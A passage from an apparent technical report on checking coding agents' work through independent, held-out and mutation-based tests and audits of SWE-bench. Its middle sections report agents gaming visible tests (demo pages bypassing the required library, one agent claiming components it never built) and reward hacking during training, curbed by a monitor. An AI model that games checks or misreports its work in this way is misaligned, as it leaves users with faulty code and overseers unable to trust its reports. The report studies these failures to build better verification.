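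Independent tests also cause false rejections. Depending on the condition, between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were wrong about the required behaviour, and one wrong test is enough to block a program. Even after a fault in the study's test runner was corrected, the most thorough verifier would have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs. When a test fails, someone therefore has to compare it with the specification before concluding that the code is wrong.

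### Working towards a visible check

An agent can understand a request perfectly and still deliver something else if its tests cover only part of what the user asked for. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) demonstrated this in *Building to the Test*. They gave agents a working data table written for the web framework React and asked for a reusable library with the same behaviour in Angular, another web framework. The required behaviour was completely specified because the agents could run the original.

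Ma and colleagues had 222 tests that compared the new table with the original. A library does nothing visible by itself, so the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. The experiment had three conditions:

- In the first, the agent had no access to the tests and had to check its own work.
- In the second, it could run the tests and see which ones passed, along with their names but not their code. The instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".
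- In the third, it had the same access, but the instructions left out this warning and some other guidance.

GitHub's Copilot agent did the task three times with Claude Opus 4.7 and three times with GPT-5.5 in each condition, for 18 runs in total. Ma and colleagues also examined four parts of each product, such as sorting and column resizing, to see whether the demonstration page used the library or contained its own copy of the behaviour.

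| Condition | Claude: tests passed | Claude: runs that bypassed the library | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests with a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, every run produced a real library with many faults. Almost every run with the tests scored near-perfectly, but in seven of those twelve runs the page bypassed the library for at least one of the four parts. The only low score among the runs with tests, 161, came from an agent that built a real library and never ran the tests.

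To confirm that the page bypassed the library, Ma and colleagues disabled the relevant library code and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library's resizing code had contributed nothing. In a Claude run with the same score, disabling the code made 12 of the 29 tests fail. One GPT-5.5 run scored 221 with a single 1,758-line file and no library, yet the agent reported that it had delivered the components.

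These agents neglected the requirement for a reusable library, which the instructions stated plainly but no test covered. They didn't exploit a fault in the tests, which measured the behaviour correctly. This small experiment involves one task and one agent product, so it can't show how common the problem is. It does show that an agent can score almost perfectly while leaving out something the instructions require. It also shows the benefit of visible tests, because the agents that worked without them missed between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours.

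*SpecBench* (2026) measures the difference between visible and hidden results on 30 larger tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check individual features. The held-out tests, which the agent never sees, check combinations of features that the specification requires. If $s_{\text{val}}(c)$ is the share of visible tests that code $c$ passes and $s_{\text{test}}(c)$ the share of held-out tests, the gap is

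$$s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c)$$

In the names example, visible tests might check merging and deleting names in an address book separately, while a held-out test adds "Ann", adds "ann" and then deletes "ANN". According to *Who Verifies the Builder?*, leading agents passed nearly all of SpecBench's visible tests but still failed held-out ones, and the gap grew with program size. *SpecBench* calls this the "reward hacking gap", where reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended task. But combinations of features are harder to get right than single features, so an honest agent that reached the limit of its ability would also have a gap. The failures included both unfinished features and code that had memorised the test inputs.

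*ImpossibleBench* separates these explanations by giving agents tests that contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut. People do something similar even when the tests don't force a shortcut. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Smith and colleagues in which novice programmers' repairs passed the tests the programmers could see but failed others.

The effect becomes stronger when developers train a model on test results. *The Verification Horizon* argues that checking code has become harder than writing it, and that training a model against any fixed check widens the gap between the check and the user's intention. In the paper's main experiment on tests, the Qwen Team used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its edit passed a task's tests. Some runs succeeded because the agent had found the original fix instead of working the problem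 out. In an analysis of the training tasks, runs in which the agent found the original fix passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs.

The team then added a monitor that examined each run's commands, network use and edits, and reduced the reward if it found a suspicious shortcut. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent looked for new kinds of shortcut to add to the monitor's list. The table gives the average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

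| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut found | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All runs that passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor scored higher on the tests but solved far fewer tasks legitimately. The tests were the same in both cases, so the improvement in legitimate solutions came from monitoring how the agent worked. However, the monitor was used both to train the model and to determine which results counted as clean. If the model learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't detect, solutions using it would be counted as successes, so the true figure may be lower than 60.5%.

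### Comparing the remedies

Developers have several ways to make checks more independent, and most of them help with only one of these problems.

| Remedy | Empty checks | Shared misreading | Working towards a visible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | no help | only if their author read the request differently | main remedy |
| Tests written before the code | help if each must fail on the old code | no help if the same agent writes both | stop the agent fitting tests to its code |
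| A different model | may test more | may read the request differently | no help if the builder sees the tests |
| A different source of information | no help | main remedy | no help by itself |
| Write-protected tests | no help | no help | stop the agent changing the tests |

Held-out tests work only if the agent sees neither their content nor their results before it finishes. Wu and colleagues require both to be hidden, because an agent that learns whether each attempt passed can adjust its code without reading the test. By this standard, the 222 tests in *Building to the Test* were visible in the second and third conditions, even though the agents never saw the test code. Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the generated test and the supporting information during refinement, and telling the model only whether its edit had passed that test. Of the edits that then passed, 8 of 14 for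 Claude and 11 of 16 for GPT-4o still failed the withheld tests.

A held-out test therefore loses its independence once its result reaches the agent. If a developer tells the agent that a hidden test failed and asks for another attempt, a pass on the second attempt is weaker evidence that the code works. Sending back a single counterexample limits how much the agent learns about the test, but the test still loses its independence. A developer can give the agent some tests to work with and keep others for a final run. According to the survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), visible tests measure whether a model can satisfy them, while hidden tests measure whether its code works more generally.

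**Tests written before the code** can't copy the code's mistakes. Wu and colleagues point out that an assertion someone revised to suit a patch is different evidence from one that existed beforehand. In the study of planted faults, the tests that the best verifier wrote before it saw the code detected faults more often than its later tests. Out of 230 chances to detect a fault, both sets succeeded in 186, the early tests alone in 27, and the later tests alone in 7. But an early test can still come from the wrong interpretation, and the agent will then write code to match. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) reports that generated tests helped agents fix bugs mainly when they agreed with the developers' own tests. Tests that didn't both fail on the faulty code and pass on the developers' fix made the agents' repairs worse.

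A different model may interpret a request differently, but the fact that it has a different name is only weak evidence that it will. Wu and colleagues note that models may share training data and common interpretations. They suggest checking whether the models actually disagree and whether a requirement supports either side.

**A different source of information** is more valuable than a different model, because it can contradict an interpretation that every model shares. *Veritas* (2026), which generates checks for agents' work, gives the example of a refund. The task may mention only returning the money, while company policy also requires the agent to get confirmation first and report afterwards. A verifier that reads only the task can't check either rule. For the names function, a verifier could read the bug report about customers imported in capitals, or a customer list that contains both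 Weiß and Weiss. More information can also lead a verifier to check for things the user never wanted, and *Veritas* reports that its checks err mainly by rejecting correct solutions.

Write-protecting the tests ensures that a pass means the code passed the tests the developer chose. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) rebuilds the agent's program from source and runs it from an account that can neither read the expected outputs nor change the score. It also gives no credit if fewer tests run than the suite declares. Checks that depended on the code being checked were a problem before coding agents existed. Wu and colleagues describe an early evaluation of automatic repairs to the PHP programming language in which the repaired version of PHP was part of the system that judged its tests.

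However, a developer can't always lock every test. An old test that expects both "Ann" and "ann" has to change if the agent does what the user asked. The developer can let the agent propose that change, review it separately from the code, and keep the other tests locked.

Even combined, these remedies can't supply an intention the user didn't express. A verifier can be fully independent of the agent and still have the same evidence about what the user wants, so the limit on automatic verdicts applies to it too.

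Developer-written tests have a similar limit. SWE-bench's tests were written by people who knew the projects, and the agents can't see them. Yet METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agents' edits that passed, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The maintainers evidently wanted things that the tests didn't check. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the figure doesn't measure the most they could achieve.

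An independent verifier can still notice gaps in the specification. The specification for one service in *Who Verifies the Builder?* deliberately left five points open, including how to ignore case in letters outside the basic English alphabet. Claude verifiers that wrote tests from the specification before seeing any code raised this point in seven of ten runs. Neither the builder nor the verifier that had the code from the start ever raised it. For the names function, the answer to the same question determines whether "Weiß" and "WEISS" are duplicates, and a verifier that raises it gives the user a chance to answer before anyone writes a test.

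## Testing the checks themselves

Tests from an independent verifier can still be too weak or too strict. A tester can measure both problems by running the tests on edits known to be wrong and counting how many pass, then running them on edits known to be correct and counting how many fail. Neither count means much alone, since a test that rejects every edit also misses no faults.

### Planting faults

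Mutation testing, which goes back to a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, creates wrong edits by planting faults in existing code. A traditional tool makes mechanical changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the checks on each changed version, called a mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the checks detect, and it also appeared in the evaluation of PatchGuru.

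For the names example, a tester might plant four faults:

- **unchanged** is the old function;
- **all-lower** converts every name to lower case and then removes repeats;
- **neighbours** removes a name only if it matches the one just before it, ignoring case;
- **empty** always returns an empty list.

P1 requires that no two output names match when case is ignored. P2 requires every input name to match some output name, and P3 requires every output name to occur in the input with the same spelling. The table shows which condition catches each fault on three inputs.

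| Faulty edit | `["Ann", "ann"]` | `["Ann", "ann", "Bo"]` | `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | P1 | P1 | P1 |
| all-lower | missed | P3 | P3 |
| neighbours | missed | missed | P1 |
| empty | P2 | P2 | P2 |
| Mutation score | 2/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

On the last input, the three conditions together catch all four faults, and each condition is necessary. Without P2, the empty list passes and the score falls to 3/4. Without P3, all-lower passes, and without P1, both unchanged and neighbours pass.

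The same conditions catch only half of the faults on `["Ann", "ann"]`, so a mutation score depends on the inputs as well as the conditions. This is a reason to keep more than the shrunk input from a property-based test. On `["A", "a"]`, for example, the conditions would miss the all-lower and neighbours faults.

The score also depends on which faults the tester plants. Planting ten variants of the empty-list fault would raise the score of any check that includes P2, but wouldn't test whether the check can detect a respelled name. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Just and colleagues in which checks that detected more planted faults also tended to detect more real ones, although the available tools couldn't imitate some kinds of real fault.

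A language model can plant faults that look more like a programmer's mistakes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. One of the file formats Astropy reads marks missing data with the word "NO", in any capitalisation. The developers' fix converts each value to capitals before comparing it with "NO". The model's faulty version accepts only "NO" and "no", the two spellings used in the developers' tests, so it passes those tests but fails on "No".

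Some changes planted to test the checks aren't faults. In one case, a model labelled its change to the plotting library Matplotlib as a fault, but the change only removed a comment. No test can detect a change that leaves the program's behaviour the same, known as an equivalent mutant, so counting it as a missed fault would unfairly lower the tests' score. SWE-ABS takes a majority vote of three LLM judgements on whether each mutant is equivalent to the original code. On a sample of 100 mutants, the vote agreed with human labels 98% of the time.

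Whether a mutant is equivalent to the original can depend on the intended behaviour. Suppose a mutant of the names function compares names with `upper()` instead of `lower()`. The results are the same for English letters, but `upper()` turns "straße" into "STRASSE", so the mutant merges "straße" with "strasse", which the original keeps separate. Nobody can say whether this mutant is faulty until the user decides how to treat ß.

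### Running correct edits

Suppose the agent's edit keeps the first spelling and a fifth mutant keeps the last, as in Reading B. P1 to P3 accept this mutant. If the user wanted the first spelling, the checks missed a fault and their score is 4/5. If the user would accept either spelling, the mutant is a correct edit and the score is 4/4. The code and the checks are the same in both cases, so the right score depends on an intention the user never stated.

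A test that requires the output to be exactly `["Ann", "Bo"]` for the input `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]` rejects all five mutants. The table compares this test with P1 to P3, counting Readings A and B as the available correct edits.

| What the user wants | Check | Faults detected | Correct edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either spelling | P1 to P3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Either spelling | Exact output | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
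| First spelling only | P1 to P3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 1 |
| First spelling only | Exact output | 5 of 5 | 1 of 1 |

Judged only by the faults it catches, the exact test is never worse than P1 to P3. A tester can see its disadvantage only by running it on a correct edit that differs from the agent's.

The correct edits therefore have to vary in ways that could affect a test's result. Five copies of one loop with different variable names will pass or fail together. Edits that use another algorithm, change a different function or word an error message differently are more useful. Real fixes vary in this way. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed textually from the developers' fixes, and some of those changed a different part of the program. A test that calls a new helper function by name will reject any edit that doesn't create that function, even if the edit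 works.

### Why adding tests can remove correct edits

Let $A(T)$ be the set of edits that pass every test in a suite $T$. If someone adds tests to make a larger suite $T'$, any edit that passes all of $T'$ must also pass all of $T$, so

$$T \subseteq T' \;\Rightarrow\; A(T') \subseteq A(T)$$

Wu and colleagues point out that when the edits stay the same and the tests give the same result each time, adding tests can remove edits from the accepted set but never add any. New tests may therefore reduce false acceptances, but they may also reject more correct edits. The only way to accept a correct edit that has been rejected is to remove or loosen a test.

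Small error rates add up quickly. If each of $n$ tests independently rejects a given correct edit with probability $e$, the suite rejects it with probability $1-(1-e)^n$. With $e = 1\%$ and 50 tests, this probability is 39%.

A lower pass rate after someone adds tests doesn't prove that the original tests were weak, because a test that demanded a randomly chosen error message would lower it too. To interpret the drop, someone has to compare the rejected edits with the request.

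If the agent also sees the new tests and tries again, the tests affect which edits it produces. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with an automatic repair tool in which larger test suites reduced overfitting, where a repair passes the tests without being correct. Larger suites could also reduce the number of correct repairs found within a fixed time limit, because running more tests left less time for trying other repairs.

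### Earlier evidence from automated program repair

Researchers encountered both kinds of error well before LLM agents, in tools that searched for small code changes to make a failing test suite pass. They call an edit that passes a given set of tests a "plausible patch", whether or not it is correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, recount two early studies. Martinez and colleagues inspected 84 plausible patches for Java bugs and found that only 11 were correct. Qi and colleagues found that most of the plausible patches they examined amounted to deleting the functionality that the failing test exercised.

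Later researchers generated extra tests to catch such patches. Wu and colleagues describe one study of 638 patches that people had already labelled as correct or wrong. Tests based on the developers' fixes rejected 274 of the 381 patches labelled wrong (72%) and 16 of the 257 labelled correct. Ten of those 16 turned out to be wrong patches that people had mislabelled. The other six were false alarms, caused by inputs the code was never meant to handle or by quirks of the developers' fixes.

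PATCH-SIM checks patches without a reference fix. It assumes that a good repair changes the program's behaviour more on failing tests than on passing ones. It rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and none of 29 correct ones, but it also rejected 16 of 194 fixes by developers (8%). The two results are compatible because, by the formula for a clean run, a check that rejects none of 29 correct patches could still have a false rejection rate of nearly 10%. Showing that a check rarely rejects correct edits therefore requires testing it on far more than a few dozen of them.

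All these counts rely on someone knowing which patches are correct. When 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgements on each, all five agreed on only 118 (62%). The developers hadn't worked on the projects, so they too had to infer the intended behaviour.

A check can also reject most wrong patches without leading to many more correct repairs. Opad, which checks for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches, but adding it to a repair tool led to only one more correctly repaired bug.

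### Weak tests in SWE-bench

Every SWE-bench task has a reference fix written by the project's developers. Several groups have compared agents' edits with these fixes to find out how many wrong edits pass the benchmark's tests.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write new tests for tasks that at least one agent had passed. They ran these tests on the reference fix and on the agents' edits, and two of them reviewed the differences in results by hand. One task from the plotting library seaborn required a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in two columns. The reference fix drops a row if either value is missing. One agent's edit dropped the missing values from each column separately, which could leave columns of different lengths and cause an error. The developers' test didn't reveal this because whenever one value in a row was missing, the other was too.

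The new tests showed that the original tests were weak in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In those 26 tasks, 584 agent edits had passed the original tests, and 92 of them (15.7%) failed the new ones. This rate covers only the tasks with weak tests, so it isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark.

UTBoost also exposed errors in how SWE-bench reads test results. The benchmark's parser uses patterns to extract each test's name and result from a text log. When an entry in Django's log ran over two lines, the parser recorded part of a description, such as "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. Yu, Zhu and colleagues repaired the parser and found errors in the recorded test names for 271 of the 500 tasks. The repair alone turned 79 passes into failures. With the new tests included, the total number of edits that had wrongly passed was 169, so the parser was involved in nearly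 half of them. Before anyone spends money on better tests, it is worth submitting an edit that is sure to fail and checking that the system reports a failure.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue, so it can miss an edit that breaks something tested in other files. Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' tests on 877 plausible patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified, setting aside failures that concerned only coding style. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference fix passed.

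PatchDiff is a tool that looks for differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the reference fix that no developer's test covers. It shows an LLM both versions, together with code that leads from existing tests to the changed functions, and asks for a test that passes on one version and fails on the other. To exclude unstable tests, PatchDiff runs each one 20 times on both versions and keeps it only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once. It found such tests for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), including 215 that had passed all the developers' tests. Two general-purpose test generators, run on 133 of the patches, found no differences, while PatchDiff found differences in 56. Much of that gap came from the generators failing to run on these projects.

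A patch can differ from the reference fix and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and were uncertain about the other 51. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 had passed all the developers' tests.

Half of the wrong patches solved the reported problem but broke something else. In SymPy, for example, creating a point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when the coordinates were real. One agent's edit removed the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted points with imaginary coordinates too. Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference fix only because that fix contained an unrelated change, and the other two differed only on invalid inputs.

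The 51 uncertain patches differed from the reference fix in ways that the issues didn't address. For example, one issue reported that Matplotlib couldn't save certain figures to a file. Both the agent's edit and the reference fix made saving work, but only the reference fix kept a figure's link to the drawing surface after loading, and nobody had specified whether it should.

These uncertain cases have a large effect on the overall estimate. Wang and colleagues applied the rate of 22 in 77 to all 260 patches, added the 23 that failed the developers' tests but that PatchDiff had not flagged, and estimated that 11% of the 877 plausible patches were wrong. That estimate counts every uncertain patch as acceptable. Counting them all as wrong would raise it to 31%. A larger sample would make each figure more precise, but narrowing the range between them would require information about what the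 developers wanted.

### Planting faults to strengthen a benchmark

SWE-ABS measures both kinds of error as it adds tests. For each task, it works through four steps:

1. An LLM writes tests from the issue, the reference fix and the developers' tests, then rewrites any that depend on details of the reference fix.
2. The tool identifies the lines of code that affect the fix or depend on it, and the LLM adds tests for lines that no test has run.
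3. The LLM plants faults in the reference fix that the developers' tests don't detect, and the three-way vote identifies any equivalent mutants.
4. If an equivalent mutant fails, the LLM loosens the test responsible. If a faulty mutant passes, the LLM writes a test that rejects it.

Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the resulting tests on 11,041 edits by 30 agents, all of which had passed the original tests of SWE-bench Verified. Of these edits, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests, and the failures came from 251 of the 500 tasks. The first-place agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth.

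Adding tests for planted faults increased rejections much more than adding tests for unexecuted lines did. The tests from the first step rejected edits in 190 tasks. Tests for unexecuted lines raised this to 198, and tests for the planted faults raised it to 251.

Despite the precautions in steps 1 and 4, many new tests were too strict. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with tests tied to the reference fix. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it displayed certain binary data. The developers' fix also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, which the issue hadn't asked for. A generated test required the text to be no longer than 42 characters, so it would have rejected any edit that stopped the crash but displayed more.

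Yu, Cao and colleagues revised or removed such tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. They describe 53 in 500 as a false rejection rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty test, not the share of correct edits rejected. The two shares can differ because an overly strict test might reject one correct edit or many.

Even after the corrections, the 53 tasks for which the LLM had written overly strict tests account for 23% of the rejected edits, though they are only about 11% of the tasks. When the researchers left them out, the number of rejected edits fell from 2,184 to 1,683. The researchers also sorted 100 rejected edits by type of error. The largest groups were faulty logic (47) and incomplete fixes (35), but their scheme had no category for correct edits.

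One example in *SWE-ABS* is open to question. An issue asked Django's developers to change how one program passes a database password to another. The reference fix converts the password to text before passing it. A new test uses a number as the password, and 25 agents' edits failed it because they didn't convert the number. *SWE-ABS*'s summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. If Django allows them, the test exposes a real fault, but if a password must always be text, the test's input is invalid. The 19.8% is therefore a more reliable measure of how many edits fail stricter tests than of how many are wrong.

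### Tests that reject correct edits

Developers usually write the test for their own fix, so the test can rely on names and messages that the fix introduced. An agent that sees only the issue cannot know them. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, then examined this problem in 2026 and stopped recommending the benchmark (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

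The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI chose tasks on which a model's results varied between repeated runs, and had experienced engineers review each at least six times. Useful Machines' *SWE-bench Verified benchmark ceiling* reports serious problems in the tests or task description for 59.4% of the 138. Whale Alert's summary, *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is contaminated by broken tests*, adds that 35.5% relied on function names missing from the task and 18.8% tested features it didn't request.

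The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which were chosen because their results were inconsistent. Choosing tasks this way also selects for overly strict tests, because even a capable agent fails a test that requires an unstated name unless it guesses the name or remembers the original fix. If none of the other 362 tasks had problems, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. The selection also leaves out tasks that models pass every time, where overly weak tests are most likely, so the audit is much more informative about false rejection than about false acceptance.

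OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* gives the figure for the 731 public tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the broken tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading, so overly strict tests explain only part of the 30%.

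This estimate covers all the public tasks, so it should be compared with the minimum of 16% for SWE-bench Verified, not the 59.4%. It doesn't cover the benchmark's private tasks. OpenAI also has some interest in finding fault with tasks its models fail, because it sells models that these benchmarks rank. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an informal audit of the whole set posted on the forum LessWrong, found a similar problem. It estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

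### Judging generated tests on many edits

The audits so far examined a benchmark's tests, but a developer who relies on an agent to write tests needs to know how well the agent's tests distinguish right edits from wrong ones. SWT-Bench, a benchmark for generated tests, checks whether a test fails on the old code and passes on the reference fix. A test that does both can distinguish those two versions of the program, but it may still misjudge other edits.

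Wu and colleagues report an experiment that used such tests to filter agents' edits. Of the edits the filter kept, 47.8% passed the benchmark's own tests, but it kept only 20% of the edits that would have passed.

Lu and colleagues built SWEPatchTest to measure both errors on a much wider range of edits. They began with 1,144 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and two other benchmarks. An LLM and then human reviewers removed tasks whose official tests were weak or tied to one implementation. The researchers also removed tasks that were consistently easy for a group of models, which left 619. They collected 82,579 different edits by coding agents for these tasks. The official tests accepted 27,749 of the edits and rejected 54,830, an average of 45 accepted and 89 rejected per task.

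Each model under evaluation wrote tests for every task. Lu and colleagues ran these tests on the old code, the reference fix and all the collected edits. The table gives averages over the 619 tasks for four of the models. The last column is the joint validation rate, the share of tasks for which the tests failed on the old code, passed on the reference fix and gave the right verdict on every edit.

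| Model | Distinguished old code from reference fix | Wrong edits rejected | Correct edits accepted | Joint validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest joint validation rate, although its lead over the two Claude models could be due to chance. Its tests rejected nearly nine in ten wrong edits, but also about half of the correct ones. Some of those rejections came from tests that reject even the reference fix, and such tests will probably reject other correct edits. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74% of wrong edits and accepting 76% of correct ones, yet its joint validation rate was only 5.49%.

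The joint rate is a strict standard, since one wrong verdict among an average of 133 edits fails a task. If each verdict were independently right 98% of the time, all 133 would be right in only 7% of tasks. Adding edits to the collection can lower the joint rate even if the tests stay the same. The separate rates for wrong and correct edits are more relevant to a developer checking a single edit.

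"Correct" here means that the edit passed the official tests. In one task, the web server Caddy had to accept several network addresses in a setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so they accepted an edit labelled incorrect. They also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't, so they rejected an edit labelled correct. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting. Both results counted as mistakes by the model, although the first might be a fault in the official tests. More than half of the tasks (342) come from SWE-bench Pro. Screening should have removed many of the flawed tasks, but it relied mostly on an LLM's judgement. The tasks were also chosen to be difficult, so generated tests may do better on routine edits.

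Measuring how often tests accept wrong edits and reject correct ones can help train models to write better tests. Lu and colleagues trained a model on examples of test writing, which they selected from the same collection in two ways. When they chose examples whose tests distinguished the old code from the reference fix, the trained model's tests rejected 59% of wrong edits and accepted 44% of correct ones. When they used the same amount of data but chose examples whose tests correctly accepted or rejected many edits, the figures rose to 64% and 50%.

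### Testing checks without a reference fix

All these audits depend on a reference fix. A developer without one can still test the checks on the old code, which they should reject, and on mutants, which are copies of the agent's edit with faults planted by a tool. But if the agent misread the request, a mutant might accidentally correct the edit, and rejecting it would count as a success even though it was the only version the user wanted.

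To look for the opposite error, rejecting an acceptable edit, the developer can run the checks on the candidate edits that an LLM wrote to find what the request leaves open. If the checks reject a candidate, the developer can look at the input that caused the failure and see whether the request, the old code or the documentation rules out the candidate's output. For example, the exact test for `["Ann", "Bo"]` rejects the candidate that keeps the last spelling, though none of these sources rules it out, so the developer can either loosen the test or ask the user which spelling to keep. If the checks accept every candidate, that is reassuring only to the extent that the candidates differ.

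## Turning test results into a decision

Most testing tools report only pass or fail. Neither verdict fits an edit that meets every stated requirement but makes a choice the user never discussed, so these tools need a third verdict, "unresolved".

A failed check justifies rejecting an edit if the code has to accept the input, the failure recurs on a second run, and the output contradicts something the developer can point to, such as a sentence in the request or the old behaviour on an input the request doesn't affect. If any of these conditions isn't met, the failure only raises a question about the edit. Naziri and colleagues used a similar rule. They counted a failure as a real fault if it violated the program's documentation, exposed a security defect, or revealed a disagreement with another implementation that specified the same behaviour. They counted it as a false alarm if the documentation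 left the behaviour unspecified. That makes sense for measuring a bug-finding tool, but a developer judging an edit needs to see such failures, because each may reflect a choice the agent made on the user's behalf.

| Finding for the names edit | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `["Ann", "ann"]` comes back unchanged | reject | The request calls these duplicates |
| `["Ann", "Bo"]` becomes `["ann", "bo"]` | reject | The request doesn't affect this list |
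| The function crashes on `[]` | reject | An empty list is valid, and the old function accepted it |
| The function crashes on `["Ann", None]` | unresolved | The developer must find out whether any caller sends `None` |
| `["Ann", "Bo", "ann"]` becomes `["ann", "Bo"]` | unresolved | Both readings fit the request |
| A test times out once | unresolved | The cause may be the test machine, so the test has to run again |
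| Every check passes and no choice is open | accept | Nothing contradicts the evidence |

Any finding in the "reject" category is enough to reject the edit, and any unresolved finding prevents automatic acceptance. Even a crash can be hard to classify. Wu and colleagues describe a correct repair that triggered a separate memory fault already in the program. The fault was real, but blaming the repair for it would require agreement on what the repair was supposed to cover.

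Wu and colleagues also want evaluators to report uncertain cases separately instead of counting them as passes or failures. There can be many such cases. For example, reviewers couldn't classify 51 of 77 PatchDiff differences. An unresolved verdict should include a question and the name of someone who can answer it, or a busy team will probably treat it as an acceptance.

### What a pass is worth

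An invented calculation shows how much a pass should change a developer's mind. Suppose that 60% of an agent's edits are right, and that a check passes 98% of right edits and 30% of wrong ones. The probability that an edit is right, given that it passed, is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.98}{0.60 \times 0.98 + 0.40 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.588}{0.708} \approx 83\%$$

Out of 1,000 edits, 588 correct and 120 incorrect ones pass the check. It rejects the other 292, of which 12 (4%) are correct.

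If a second check has the same error rates as the first, its benefit depends on whether it makes the same mistakes. The two checks' errors are independent if wrong edits that pass the first check are no more likely than other wrong edits to pass the second, and right edits that fail the first are no more likely than other right edits to fail the second.

| Second check | Right edits that pass both | Wrong edits that pass both | Probability that a passing edit is right |
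|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 576 | 36 | 94% |
| Passes 84 of the 120 wrong edits that passed the first | 576 | 84 | 87% |
| Shares every error | 588 | 120 | 83% |

A second check that makes all the same errors as the first adds no information, however many tests it contains. If the same model writes both checks from the same request, the result will probably be between 83% and 94%.

Misread requests limit how much further checks can help. Suppose 60 of the 400 wrong edits follow a reading the user didn't want, and every check based on the request passes them. If each check passes 120 wrong edits, including these 60, and the checks are otherwise independent, an edit that passes two checks has an 89% probability of being right. More checks never raise this much above 90%, because the 60 misread edits always pass and each new check rejects another 2% of the right edits. Asking the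 user which reading they want could eliminate all 60.

The share of edits that are right to begin with matters just as much, so a check that is good enough for one agent can be nearly useless for another. Wu and colleagues describe 1,988 patches from an automatic repair tool called PraPR, all of which passed their tests. People had labelled only 83 of them correct. A pass on the invented check would raise the probability that one of these patches is correct from 4% to only 12%.

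A filter can also make results worse by rejecting correct edits. In another study that Wu and colleagues describe, ten repair tools ranked their candidate patches for each bug, and the top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases. Filtering the candidates with PATCH-SIM, which rejects patches that change the behaviour of passing tests too much, reduced this to 127. A newer filter, PRISM, increased it from 176 to 185.

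Suppose that a wrong edit takes 100 minutes to find and undo later, that rejecting a right edit leads to 20 minutes of repeated work, and that a person needs 10 minutes to determine whether an edit is right. If $p$ is the probability that the edit is right, the expected time lost is $100(1-p)$ minutes for accepting it, $20p$ minutes for rejecting it and 10 minutes for asking.

| Evidence | $p$ | Accept | Reject | Ask | Cheapest |
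|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failed check | 4% | 96 | 1 | 10 | reject |
| One passed check | 83% | 17 | 17 | 10 | ask |
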